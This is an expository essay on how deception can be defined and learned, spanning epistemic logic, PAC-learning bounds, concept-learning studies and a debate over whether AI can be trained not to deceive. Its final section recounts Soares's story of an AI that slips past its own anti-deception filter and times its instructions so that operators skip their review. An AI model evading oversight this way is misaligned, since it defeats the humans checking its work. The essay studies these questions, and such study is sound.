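The definition as it stands is simple enough for a program to apply. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that checks every possible state of a small game, and used it while training S. S learned to deceive without the program, but learned the best honest policy when the program rejected every policy it found deceptive. They also tried a cruder method, which removed S's influence on T's decision during training. That worked for the weak defender but failed in a second game, where S sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and T has to guess it from S's report. In one round out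 of ten, S can gain by getting T to guess wrong. Without any influence on T, S had no reason to report the number truthfully either, and learned nothing. A method that only prevents speakers from causing beliefs cannot separate honest speakers from deceivers, because both cause beliefs.

### Lying as a change in what people believe

Dynamic epistemic logic starts from belief instead of behaviour. In this logic, a person believes whatever is true in every situation they consider possible, and an announcement changes which situations they consider possible. Before the child speaks, the adult considers two situations possible, one with the sticker under the red cup and one with it under the blue. The child considers only the first possible. If she says "blue" and he believes her, he then considers only the second possible, while she still considers only the first possible.

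In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) classifies an announcement of p by what the speaker believes beforehand. It is truthful if she believes p, a lie if she believes ¬p, and a bluff if she believes neither, like the child who has forgotten where she put the sticker. An honest mistake is therefore truthful even though p is false, and a double bluff is also truthful.

This logic also shows why it matters whose belief is whose. In a simpler version, all announcements come from an outsider whom everybody hears and believes. If the child's lie is represented as the outsider falsely announcing that "the child believes the sticker is under the blue cup", the child comes to believe her own lie. Since she already believes the opposite, she is left with no situation she considers possible. Van Ditmarsch therefore makes the speaker a separate person, whose lie changes the hearer's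 beliefs but not her own.

The lie's effect depends on the hearer. Suppose the adult has peeked and already believes the sticker is under the red cup. In Van Ditmarsch's account, a credulous hearer accepts "blue" anyway and ends up with contradictory beliefs, a sceptical hearer ignores it, and a third kind of hearer replaces his old belief with the new one.

People can also lie about what they know, and such a lie can become true. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch discusses, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each has heard only their own number, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, so Bill can tell that she doesn't have 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne works out that he could know it only if he had 1, so she says that she now knows his number, which is an honest mistake. Bill knows that she has either 2 or 4, and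 with 4 she would have seen that he was lying. He concludes that she has 2, so he now knows her number, as he had claimed.

Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out intention, so the logic cannot distinguish a lie from an ironic remark, since in both the speaker says something she believes to be false. Nor does it explain the double bluff, because none of the three hearers would take "red" as a reason to lift the blue cup. The formula from Sakama and colleagues includes intention, but Top and colleagues point out that it belongs to a static logic, which cannot represent how a lie changes anyone's beliefs. A speaker deceives only by intending to change someone's beliefs and succeeding, so a definition has to include the intention and represent the change.

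Most such logics also assume that people can follow any amount of nesting. Top and colleagues instead give each person an order of theory of mind, the number of times that person can switch perspectives. Someone at order 0 can think about facts and behaviour but not about other minds. Someone at order 2 can attribute at most order 1 to other people.

In one example from Top and colleagues, a speaker believes p but says that she does not. A hearer at order 0 cannot make sense of a statement about her beliefs, so he ignores it and remains unsure about p. In the cups game, such a hearer would learn nothing from "I don't think it's under the red cup", though "It isn't under the red cup" could fool him. Top and colleagues also consider hearers who ignore only the part they can't follow. They would treat "I believe it's under the blue cup" as "It's under the blue cup", so the lie would work.

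Their logic cannot express intentions, but we can count switches to a person's intentions in the same way as switches to her beliefs. The child then needs one switch to plan the lie and two to plan the double bluff. To classify either act, an onlooker has to see that the child intends the adult to have a certain belief, which takes a switch to the child and then to the adult. Recognising a lie as an attempt to deceive therefore takes one more switch than telling it, which may be one reason why children lie before they understand what deception is.

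The onlooker needs only one switch to apply the rival rule, "she says something she believes to be false", because the rule doesn't mention the adult. A learner that could make only one switch could learn this rule, but it could not learn the rule that also covers the double bluff, however many examples it saw.

### A false belief caused by accident

A person can cause the result she intended in a way she did not intend. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law*, a gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise startles a herd of water buffalo, which trample the victim to death.

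A similar case can arise in the cups game. The child leans forward and says "blue", intending to lie, but a passing lorry drowns out her voice. As she leans, her elbow jogs the table, and a scrap of sticker backing from an earlier round slides out from under the blue cup. The adult sees it, concludes that the sticker is there and lifts the cup. The child intended him to have this false belief, and she caused it by leaning forward to speak. Still, it sounds wrong to say that she deceived him, because her attempt failed and she got what she wanted by luck.

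D4 requires evidence, which excludes brain surgery but doesn't clearly exclude this case, because the scrap is evidence and the child brought it to light. Cohen's definition excludes this case because she communicated nothing, but it has trouble with the fake rabbit. D1 excludes this case by requiring that the deceiver cause the belief *intentionally*. This works only because "she caused it intentionally" already means more than "she intended it and she caused it", and a definition built from the separate components would have to explain the difference.

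A formal definition of intention can easily exclude some accidents. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, point out that Louis thought the pedestrian was very unlikely to be his uncle and would have preferred not to hit anyone, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, reach the same conclusion with a fuller version of the test for intention, which they apply to the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. They prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, according to those beliefs, its decision actually caused the outcome. Louis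 believed that hitting the pedestrian would not harm his uncle, so by this test he didn't kill him intentionally.

The definition also requires the agent to intend the outcome in the circumstances that actually arise. For example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, but one submarine never receives its signal, picks a direction at random and happens to head for the mines. The spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he did.

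Whether this fuller definition excludes the child's fluke depends on her picture. If she has considered that a lorry might drown her out, then in her picture her words make no difference when one does. She did not intentionally cause the belief, just as the spy did not intentionally cause the submarine's course. But if she never thought about noise, and her picture is simply that she speaks and he believes her, then her speaking causes the belief in her picture. It also caused the belief in fact, by way of her elbow. The definition does not compare the two routes, so it does not exclude the fluke. Nor does it exclude the fluke if she had thought of the scrap as a remote possibility, because a result can be intended without being likely.

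It can be hard to tell which picture an agent has, as Ward and colleagues found when they tried the test on the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test seems to imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once his knowing was guaranteed. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned it, much as Louis had not recognised his uncle.

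Dynamic epistemic logic handles the fluke less well. It assumes that messages arrive instantly and without fail, so a lorry cannot drown one out. If we compare only the beliefs before and after, the fluke is identical to a successful lie, because the child believes r throughout and the adult ends up believing ¬r. We can model the appearance of the scrap as a separate event, which then accounts for the adult's belief. But whoever writes the model has to decide to add that event, and so has already distinguished the fluke from the lie.

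A more promising approach is to look at the steps of the plan. On Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that intends a result also intends the steps needed to reach it. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to operate the machine. The child intends the adult to hear "blue", to conclude that she believes it, and so to believe it himself. If deception requires the false belief to come about through these steps, the case of the scrap is rightly excluded, because the adult never heard her.

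But suppose the lorry drowns out only part of her answer, and he thinks she said "red". He distrusts her, so he concludes that she believes the sticker is under the blue cup, and he believes it too. He now has both beliefs she intended, the second because of the first, but he reached the first by mishearing her. It is hard to say whether she has deceived him. We can't settle this from her plan unless we also decide how closely each step has to match it. If he had read her lips instead of hearing her, nobody would hesitate to say she had deceived him. Donald Davidson, who brought deviant causal chains to philosophers' attention, said the result must come about "in the right way" and doubted that anyone could specify what that way is.

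This is probably less of a problem for a learner than for someone writing a definition. The same puzzle arises for killing, breaking a window and anything else people do intentionally, so a learner who can already tell what someone did on purpose from what she brought about by luck can apply that ability to deception. But the learner then has to start with the concept of causing something *intentionally*, as well as the concepts of intention and causing, and philosophers have not agreed on how to build the first from the other two.

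## How many examples a learner with the components would need

Suppose a learner understands belief, falsity, intention and causing something intentionally, and can put one attitude inside another. It still has to find out which of the many possible combinations people call deception. It can do this by looking for a rule that fits a set of examples, each labeled "deception" or "not deception". By a standard calculation in computer science, a few hundred examples are enough for this learner if they come at random. Far fewer can be enough if someone chooses them well.

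### The standard bound

The calculation uses a theory of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and that *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys. In this theory, a learner sees random examples from some source and then has to classify new cases from the same source. The learner can't be guaranteed to find exactly the right rule, because rare cases may never come up and the examples may be unrepresentative. The theory therefore requires only that the learner be *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with a probability of at least 1 − δ it finds a rule that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new cases.

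Suppose the learner has a finite set H of possible rules, and picks any rule in H that fits all its examples. If |H| is the number of rules in the set and ln is the natural logarithm, this many examples are enough:

m = (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) / ε

A bad rule, meaning one that misclassifies more than 5% of cases, gets a random example right less than 95% of the time, so the chance that it fits 100 examples is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But with 59,049 rules to choose from, as many as 350 bad ones could be expected to fit 100 examples by luck. After 280 examples, the chance that even one bad rule still fits is below 3.5%. In general, the chance that some bad rule fits m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Setting |H|e^(−εm) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

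The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. If ε is 5%, making the set of rules a thousand times bigger adds only about 138 examples, so the number of possible concepts is less of an obstacle to learning than one might think. Servedio describes the number of examples as proportional to the length of the description needed to specify a rule.

### Three kinds of learner

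Let ε and δ both be 0.05, so that ln (1/δ) is about 3.00. The simplest learner describes each case by ten yes-or-no features and considers only conjunctions, which are lists of features that must be present or absent. A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, of them. The natural logarithm of 59,049 is 10.99, and (10.99 + 3.00) / 0.05 comes to about 280 examples. The learner can also find its rule quickly by starting with one that requires every feature to be both present and absent, then dropping each requirement that a positive example fails to meet.

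This learner cannot learn what deception is if its features record only whether each component is present, because an honest mistake then has the same features as a lie. Letting it consider every possible rule over the same ten features wouldn't help, and would make learning much slower. Ten features give 1,024 distinct cases, and a rule can include or exclude each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. The bound is then 14,256 examples, many more than there are distinct cases.

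A learner that considers every rule cannot generalise, because for any case it hasn't seen, half the rules that fit its examples include the case and half exclude it. It therefore has to see nearly all the cases, but that would not take 14,256 examples. If all 1,024 cases were equally common, about 3,070 random examples would normally show it 95% of them. Gogate, who works out both the 280 and the 14,256 in the lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory*, points out that the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one, and is a gross overestimate in practice.

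A learner that can nest attitudes does much better. Let p be a proposition, such as "the sticker is under the blue cup", and let each label record whether someone deceives a hearer into believing p. The learner can put four operators in front of p: "she believes that", "he believes that", "she intends that" and "not". Using up to four of these at a time, repeats allowed, it can build 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 formulas. It can join three different formulas with "and" to make 341 × 340 × 339 / 6 = 6,550,610 rules. The natural logarithm of this number is 15.70, so 374 examples are enough. They are still enough if the learner also considers rules with only one or two formulas.

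One of these rules is Bₛ ¬p ∧ Iₛ Bₕ p ∧ Bₕ p, which means that she believes p is false, she intends him to believe p, and he believes it. This rule doesn't require her to cause his belief, as the traditional definition D1 does. We can add a fifth operator, "she intentionally causes it to be the case that". D1 then has three parts: she intentionally causes him to believe p, p is false, and she believes that p is false. Five operators give 781 formulas and about 79 million three-part rules, and the bound rises to only 424 examples.

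| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | ln of that number | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of ten features | 59,049 | 10.99 | 280 |
| Three nested formulas, four operators | 6.55 million | 15.70 | 374 |
| Three nested formulas, five operators | 79.1 million | 18.19 | 424 |
| Any number of nested formulas, four operators | 2³⁴¹ | 236.4 | 4,788 |
| Every rule over ten features | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 709.8 | 14,256 |

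The fourth row has the same 341 formulas as the second, but without the limit of three parts the learner needs almost thirteen times as many examples. So to learn fast, a learner with the components must also prefer short rules.

### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only if the right rule is among the 79 million in the set. If allowing a false belief sometimes counts as deception, depending on what the victim could expect others to tell him, none of them is right. More examples would then only show the learner that every rule fails.

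It also assumes that the learner perceives the components without error, which is unrealistic because nobody can see beliefs and intentions directly. Suppose a learner judges each of a rule's three parts correctly 95% of the time. It will get at least one part wrong in about 14% of cases, or roughly 60 of the 424 examples. Not all of these errors will change the rule's verdict, but a learner that insists on a perfect fit will reject the right rule if even one of them does, or if even one example is mislabelled.

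This calculation leaves out the time needed to search for the rule. A computer can try 79 million rules fairly quickly, but a child can't, and as Servedio explains, finding a rule that fits is often computationally hard even with plenty of examples. The bound therefore shows how much evidence a learner needs, but not whether the learner can use it.

The most serious limitation for deception is that the learner may get 5% of cases wrong. Suppose one case in a thousand is a double bluff. The chance that 424 random examples include none is about 65%. A learner that misclassified every double bluff, but nothing else, would be wrong in only 0.1% of cases, so it would easily count as approximately correct despite having the wrong concept.

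### Whether people prefer short rules

Psychologists have tested whether people find short rules easier to learn, usually with invented categories. Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), used drawings of amoebas with three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. He measured a rule's length by how many times its shortest formula mentions a feature. "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" has a length of 1 because it reduces to "large", while "large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened and has a length of 4.

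Feldman tested 41 types of rule in six families, with 20 to 57 participants per family. Participants saw all the amoebas for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of a species, and then classified them one at a time. They made more mistakes when the rule's shortest formula was longer, and fewer when the members were the smaller group. Together these two factors explained about half the variation in the results. But participants had already seen every amoeba with its label, so the experiment mostly shows that short rules are easier to remember, and is weaker evidence about how people classify new cases.

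Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, tested how people classify new cases after seeing a few examples. The cases were amoebas that varied in seven features, giving 128 possible amoebas. On each run, a participant saw three to six members of a species and two non-members, then classified all 128 without feedback. Over 140 runs with 47 students, people mostly seemed to use rules with only one or two features.

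The students sometimes chose a rule that did not fit all the examples. On one run, a student's answers matched a one-feature rule for 97% of the amoebas, although this rule was wrong about one of the five examples and another one-feature rule fitted all five. The learner in the standard bound accepts only rules that fit every example, so it would have rejected the student's rule.

Goodman and colleagues explain such behaviour with a model that weighs a rule's simplicity against its mistakes. The model starts by giving each rule a probability that falls steeply with the rule's length. In their illustration with four features, a one-feature rule starts out almost 29,000 times as probable as a rule that mentions all four. Each example that a rule gets wrong then lowers its probability by a fixed factor, but never to zero, because the example may be a fluke or have the wrong label. A simple rule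 that gets two of nine examples wrong ends up more probable than a longer rule that gets all nine right if mislabelled examples are common, but less probable if they are rare.

This model can tolerate a few wrong labels, unlike the learner in the standard bound, but that tolerance can also lead it to a wrong concept of deception. After hundreds of plain lies and one double bluff, it may keep the rule "she says something she believes to be false" and treat the double bluff as mislabeled.

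In the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016), 1,596 people online tried to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. For each of up to 25 sets of coloured shapes, they judged which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers. There were 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "same shape as a blue object". People were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing. Several models that gave more weight to short rules predicted people's answers better than a model that used the same kind of rules without this weighting.

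That is good evidence of a preference for short rules in tasks like this one. However, Piantadosi and colleagues chose meanings that rules could express, and they don't claim that rules can express most everyday concepts. Large language models show a similar preference. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that models inferring a numerical concept from labelled examples did better when the concept had a shorter formula.

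### How the components make a rule short

The length of a rule depends on which concepts the learner already has. Piantadosi and colleagues give the example "red or square, but not both". A learner that has only "and", "or" and "not" has to mention each feature twice, while a learner that already has a concept for "one or the other but not both" has to mention each only once.

The intention to deceive works the same way in the cups game. Suppose a learner records only which cup the child thinks the sticker is under, and which cup she wants the adult to think it is under. The child intends to deceive the adult if the two differ. Without further concepts, the learner has to express this as "she thinks red and wants him to think blue, or she thinks blue and wants him to think red". This formula applies only to cups, and it has length 4, the most that any rule about two features needs.

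A learner with the concepts of belief, falsity and intention can instead use the rule "she wants him to believe something she thinks is false", which applies equally well to Pavel's train journey. This is probably the best argument that the components make deception easier to learn. The components replace a list of particular combinations with one short rule, which learners who prefer short rules will consider early. In Goodman and colleagues' model, too, a learned concept can serve as a feature in later concepts.

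But some wrong rules are also short when built from these components. "She says something false" needs only the ideas of saying and falsity. "She says something she believes to be false" also needs her belief. "She intends him to believe something she believes to be false" needs an intention and both people's beliefs. A learner that tried the shortest rules first would start with false statements, move to untruthful ones, and reach the intention to deceive only when its examples had ruled out both. This may be part of why children in older studies called honest mistakes lies.

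### Examples that rule out the rivals

A learner can use the wrong rule for a long time and still be right in most cases. In the experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, someone who thought that "wudsy" meant "one of the largest" would usually be right if it really meant "the only largest". The two meanings differ only when there is a tie, so the learner has to see a tie to find the mistake.

The table applies four rival rules to six cases. "False belief" means a false belief about the matter in question, such as where the sticker is. The third rule concerns what the speaker herself believes to be false. The last column gives the result under D1.

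| Case | Makes a false statement | Makes an untruthful statement | Intends a false belief | Causes a false belief | Deceives, on D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie that the adult believes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest mistake that he believes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Double bluff that works | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lie that he sees through | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lie that he believes but is true by chance | no | yes | yes | no | no |
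| Cheating student's denial to the dean | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The believed lie fits all four rules, but correct labels for the honest mistake and the double bluff rule out every rule except "intends a false belief". A learner choosing among these four rules therefore needs two well-chosen examples. For random examples, the standard bound is 88 examples.

"Intends a false belief" still differs from D1, because it includes lies that the adult sees through. If the teacher labels such a lie "not deception", the learner has to combine two of the rules and require that the speaker both intends and causes a false belief. This combination agrees with D1 in all six cases. If the teacher counts a failed attempt as deception, as some psychologists do, the learner will keep the simpler rule and learn the concept of *trying* to deceive.

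A learner with 79 million rules to choose from would need more than two examples, but choosing its own examples could greatly reduce the number. Servedio describes a version of Valiant's theory in which the learner can make up cases and ask for their labels. At best, each label rules out half the remaining rules, so 27 labels would be enough to find any one rule if the rules all differed and the learner could always find a case that split them evenly. In practice, many of the rules are equivalent, and such cases may be hard to find. Still, this suggests that a learner that can ask good questions might need dozens of examples, while one given random examples needs hundreds.

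Philosophers have already found many good cases to ask about. A counterexample to a definition is a case on which two rules disagree, so a correct label for it rules out at least one of them. The child's glance at the blue cup, which maintains a false belief, separates D1 from D3. Surgery that gives Ben a belief in vampires separates D3 from D4. Such cases are rare in everyday life, so a learner would hardly ever see them in random examples, but a teacher could describe them in a few sentences.

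This works only if the teacher knows the right label. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about whether Michael deceives Gertrude about the bridge when he has no idea whether it is safe. If half a learner's teachers label the case "deception" and half label it "not deception", no rule can fit all the labels, so a learner that requires a perfect fit will reject every rule. If the learner tolerates errors, the case won't help it choose between rules, because every rule will get half the labels wrong.

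A preference for short rules doesn't settle this dispute either. D1's condition on the deceiver's belief (Bₛ ¬p) and D2's (¬Bₛ p) have the same parts in a different order, so neither is shorter. Cases like Michael's are common, so learners who adopted different conditions would disagree about many ordinary conversations.

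## Whether the lack of an agreed definition makes deception hard to learn

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of deceiving, and some people who worry about AI take this as a sign that a machine will struggle to learn what deception is. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued this in 2023, in the discussion of Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had given a different reason for doubting that developers can simply train an AI not to deceive. The commenter's argument has five steps:

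1. There are vastly many possible categories, because any set of things at all could be one.
2. An ordinary amount of training data can pick out one of them only if it is *natural*, meaning that it is among the few that the learner favours from the start.
3. Nobody can define deceptive behaviour precisely, and what counts as deceptive is complicated and depends on the context.
4. Deceptive behaviour is therefore probably not a natural category.
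5. A system trained on ordinary data not to deceive will therefore probably learn to avoid some other category, which fits the data but classes new cases differently.

The commenter was cautious about the fourth step, and offered the missing definition only as a hint that the category may be unnatural.

The first two steps are largely right, since a learner must favour some categories over others to generalise. But which categories it favours depends on the learner, and the rule for deception is short only for a learner that already has concepts such as belief and intention. A category can therefore be natural for a particular learner even if nobody has written down its definition, so the step from "nobody can define it" to "it is not natural" needs further support.

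### Poetry and people

Another commenter objected that the argument would rule out machine learning altogether, since what a model usefully learns is always a tiny fraction of what it could have learned. Poetry has no agreed definition either, yet language models learned to write it before they were any good at arithmetic, which seems a much more natural category.

A simpler case shows why counting possibilities can mislead. If a neural network is trained on ten points that lie on a straight line, infinitely many curves fit those points, and only one of them is straight. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers rather than picking a curve at random, and many different settings of those numbers can produce the same simple curve. The number of possible curves therefore doesn't show how likely the network is to learn the line.

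The first commenter replied that nobody had set out to teach the models poetry. They picked it up while learning to predict the next word in all kinds of text, so developers never had to specify what a poem is. But to train a model not to deceive, developers have to punish deception and not something else, so they need some way to identify it. This is a reasonable point about training, but it seems to support the case that models can learn the *concept*, since the text that taught them about poetry is also full of lies, frauds and arguments about who misled whom. The commenter accepted that a model trained on descriptions of deception could produce good examples of it.

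The objector also pointed out that people learn not to deceive. The first commenter answered that people have helpful built-in biases and still don't reliably avoid deceiving each other. On this view, evolution gave people substitutes for a rule against deception, such as empathy and a sense of reciprocity, which often fail. The objector thought these biases could not be very precise, because genes are too short to encode anything very unnatural.

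Both sides confuse having the concept of deception with being inclined not to deceive. A swindler understands deception very well, so his dishonesty is no evidence that the concept is hard to learn. The point about built-in biases is better, because children may start out with an interest in other people's minds that a machine lacks, and that interest may help them find the right category.

The first commenter thought that ten times as much honesty training would not solve the problem, and compared it to teaching someone a language by repeating one sentence ten times as often. This fits how learning works, since the choice of examples can matter more than their number. But it changes the complaint from needing an impossible number of examples to needing better ones, which is a much easier problem for a developer.

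### Mistakes at the edges

The commenter's strongest answer to the poetry example was that nobody is hurt if two models disagree about whether a page of unmetered prose is a poem, whereas a powerful system whose idea of deception differs slightly from ours may do serious harm in the cases where the two ideas differ. The commenter pictured poetry as a compact shape that a sphere can roughly enclose, and deception as a spiky one with tendrils in all directions, so a learner could capture most of it and miss the parts that matter.

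The usual guarantee about learning from examples covers only new cases that come from the same source as the training examples, and a system that searches for plans does not take them from that source. Suppose the system wrongly judges one in a thousand deceptive plans to be not deceptive. If it considers a thousand deceptive plans, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system that keeps searching until it finds a plan it may use will therefore tend to find deceptive plans that it has misjudged.

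But this risk doesn't depend on whether anyone has defined deception. A learner that had a precisely defined concept slightly wrong would run the same risk. A vague concept is safe enough if its unclear cases are harmless, so it matters which cases are unclear. Few systems will need to know whether brain surgery can be deception, and there are other reasons to forbid it. The dispute about silence matters much more, and so does the dispute about Michael, who vouches for a bridge with no idea whether it is safe, because an AI system can easily do what he does.

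Developers do not have to wait for philosophers to settle these disputes. They can decide that confident guesses and misleading omissions both count as deception, and label their examples accordingly. The commenter doubted that anyone could draw a neat boundary guaranteed to enclose the whole spiky shape. It is easy to write a rule that encloses most of it, such as "never do anything that leaves someone with a false belief, or lets him keep one", but this rule also forbids honest mistakes and would have the passenger on the train correct every stranger who gets the capital of Australia wrong. It is harder to find a boundary that is wide enough to be safe and still leaves the system useful, though it need not match the ordinary meaning of the word exactly.

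### Fodor on missing definitions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that almost no ordinary concept has a definition. One of his examples is the verb "paint". Covering a surface with paint is not enough to count as painting it, because a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders in paint has not painted them. Adding that an agent must cover the surface intentionally is not enough either, because Michelangelo intentionally covers the bristles of his brush when he dips it in paint, and he is not painting the brush. Proposed definitions of deceiving have met similar counterexamples. Yet small children use the word "paint" without difficulty, despite these problems in defining it.

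If Fodor is right, painting and nearly everything else that people and machines have learned to recognise also lack definitions, so deception's lack of one is very weak evidence that it is an unnatural category. The commenter also mentioned that deception is complicated and depends on context, which may be a better reason to think so.

Fodor's view gives much less support to the idea that a learner could acquire the concept of deception by combining other concepts. He thought that a concept without a definition has no parts. If *deceive* has no definition, then on his view it is not built from belief, falsity, intention and causing, even if everyone who deceives intends someone to have a false belief.

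He had a linguistic argument for a similar conclusion about "kill" and "cause to die". John can cause Bill to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but it is odd to say that John *killed* Bill on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. "Deceive" seems to behave the same way. If Ann posts a forged letter on Saturday and Tom reads it on Sunday, she causes him to believe something false on Sunday by posting it on Saturday, but it sounds wrong to say that she deceived him on Sunday by posting it on Saturday. This suggests that "deceive" and "cause to believe falsely" are not exact synonyms. It is weaker evidence that the concept has no parts, because the difference might lie in how English verbs combine with dates.

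Fodor also denied that people learn such concepts by testing guesses. To test the guess that "deceive" applies to acts of a certain kind, a learner must already be able to think of acts of that kind. If the concept has no parts, that requires already having the concept. For a long time he therefore held that most ordinary concepts are innate. In *Concepts* (1998), he suggested instead that people acquire the concept *doorknob* because human minds react in a certain way to typical doorknobs.

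A pessimist about AI could use this to argue instead that people may acquire the concept of deception from a few typical cases because of how human minds react to them, and that a machine might acquire some other concept from the same cases. The worry is reasonable, but it would apply equally to doorknobs, which machines have learned to recognise.

### Lying as a matter of degree

A concept could have parts without having a definition. According to prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, people class things by how much they resemble a typical case. The features of the typical case count towards membership, but none of them has to be present in every member. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay applied this idea to the word "lie" in 1981.

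Coleman and Kay proposed that a typical lie has three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of features, and asked 67 people whether the character in each had lied and how sure they were. They converted each response to a score from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7 (definitely a lie), then averaged the scores for each story. Mary's remark about Valentino's illness comes from one of these stories.

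| Story | Statement is false | Speaker believes it is false | Speaker intends to deceive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe ate the cake and says he didn't | yes | yes | yes | 6.96 |
| Katerina says she is ill to avoid a test, and turns out to have measles | no | yes | yes | 5.16 |
| A guest politely praises a dismal party, not expecting his hostess to believe him | yes | yes | no | 4.70 |
| A sports fan tells a boss who expects the excuse that he is ill, and turns out to be | no | yes | no | 4.61 |
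| A boy off to play pool says he is going by the candy store, not knowing that it has moved | yes | no | yes | 3.66 |
| Mary on Valentino | no | no | yes | 3.48 |
| A nurse who has confused two charts gives a doctor the wrong answer | yes | no | no | 2.97 |
| A golfer truthfully says who stepped on a ball | no | no | no | 1.06 |

The more features a story had, the more it tended to count as a lie, but some features counted more than others. On average, a story scored about 2.6 points higher if the speaker believed the statement was false, 1.5 higher if he intended to deceive, and 1.0 higher if the statement was false. If we start from 1.6 and add the amounts for the features a story has, we come within about half a point of every score in the table. This shows how simple a prototype can be, although fitting eight scores with four numbers is not a very demanding test.

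A concept can be easy to learn without a definition. Suppose a learner can already recognise the three features, and has to find out how much weight to give each one and what total makes something a lie. Different weights and thresholds can divide the eight combinations of features into lies and non-lies in only 104 ways. By the standard bound, about 150 random examples would be enough, which is fewer than the bound gives for a strict rule built from nested attitudes.

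Coleman and Kay's prototype still depends on the components, since one of its three features is an intention to deceive. It differs from a definition only in the last step, where it adds the features up instead of requiring all of them. So a learner could build the features by combining components even if Coleman and Kay are right about how people use them.

It is less certain that they are right. Averages can hide disagreement. A score of 4.70 may mean that most people found the polite guest a borderline case, or that some were sure he lied and others were sure he didn't. People also give graded answers about concepts that have definitions. In a 1983 study by Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman, people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, though every whole number is either odd or even.

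The scores even fit a strict yes-or-no rule, "he says something he believes to be false". All four stories in which the speaker believes the statement is false score above the middle of the scale, and the other four score below it, so a learner using this rule could match the average verdict on every story. That would be a reasonable rule for lying, but it is one of the rival rules that a learner of deception has to reject. Because the study is about lying, it also can't show whether people treat *deceiving* as a matter of degree.

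### Why prototypes combine badly

Prototypes are harder to combine than definitions. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Someone who knew only the first two prototypes could not work out the third. Fodor and Ernest Lepore used this example to argue that concepts cannot be prototypes, because prototypes do not combine the way concepts do. Some combinations, such as "not a cat", don't seem to have a prototype at all.

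The same goes for the parts of deception. A typical false belief is an error, such as thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a typical intention is to do something oneself, such as make lunch. Neither gives much idea of a typical deception, which might be a denial by someone in trouble. People who speak usually mean to inform, so a learner who combined a typical false belief with a typical intention to tell somebody something would end up with an honest mistake.

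Anyone who knows what pets and fish are knows that a pet fish has to be both, even if he has never seen a goldfish. Some psychologists therefore think that a concept has a core, which determines what falls under it, as well as a prototype, which helps people recognise cases quickly. A learner with concepts like this could combine the cores of belief, falsity and intention to work out which cases are deception, and learn from experience what typical cases look like. The pet fish example is a serious problem only for a learner whose component concepts are just prototypes.

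### Having the concept and failing to apply it

Soares thinks an AI could come to deceive people through a series of reasoning steps, none of which is deceptive. He illustrates this with a story he admits is fanciful. His view does not rely on any of the claims above about definitions.

An AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory that people run. Its developers have trained it not to deceive, and as a result something in it shuts down any line of thought that looks like the start of a deception. The story then goes as follows:

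- The AI checks its latest instructions for problems. It notices that longer instructions have led to longer and longer delays, and estimates a chance of more than 1% that these ones will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
- In fact the delays occur because the operators stop to review long instructions. The AI cannot think about avoiding their review, because such thoughts get shut down. It looks for patterns in the delays instead, and stalls when it gets close to the reason.
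- A part of the AI that monitors its reasoning notices the stall and tries a method that has worked elsewhere. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, in which some of the numbers represent how carefully each operator tends to check.
- The AI solves the abstract problem. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday, and to send the long instructions after a dozen or so much smaller requests.

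The mechanism that blocks deceptive thoughts has never had to work on abstract networks, and extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Developers can't forbid the other steps either, because looking at a problem in a new way is a large part of intelligence. Soares thinks the AI deceives the operators because deception really would serve its aims, and a good general problem-solver tends to find and use such facts.

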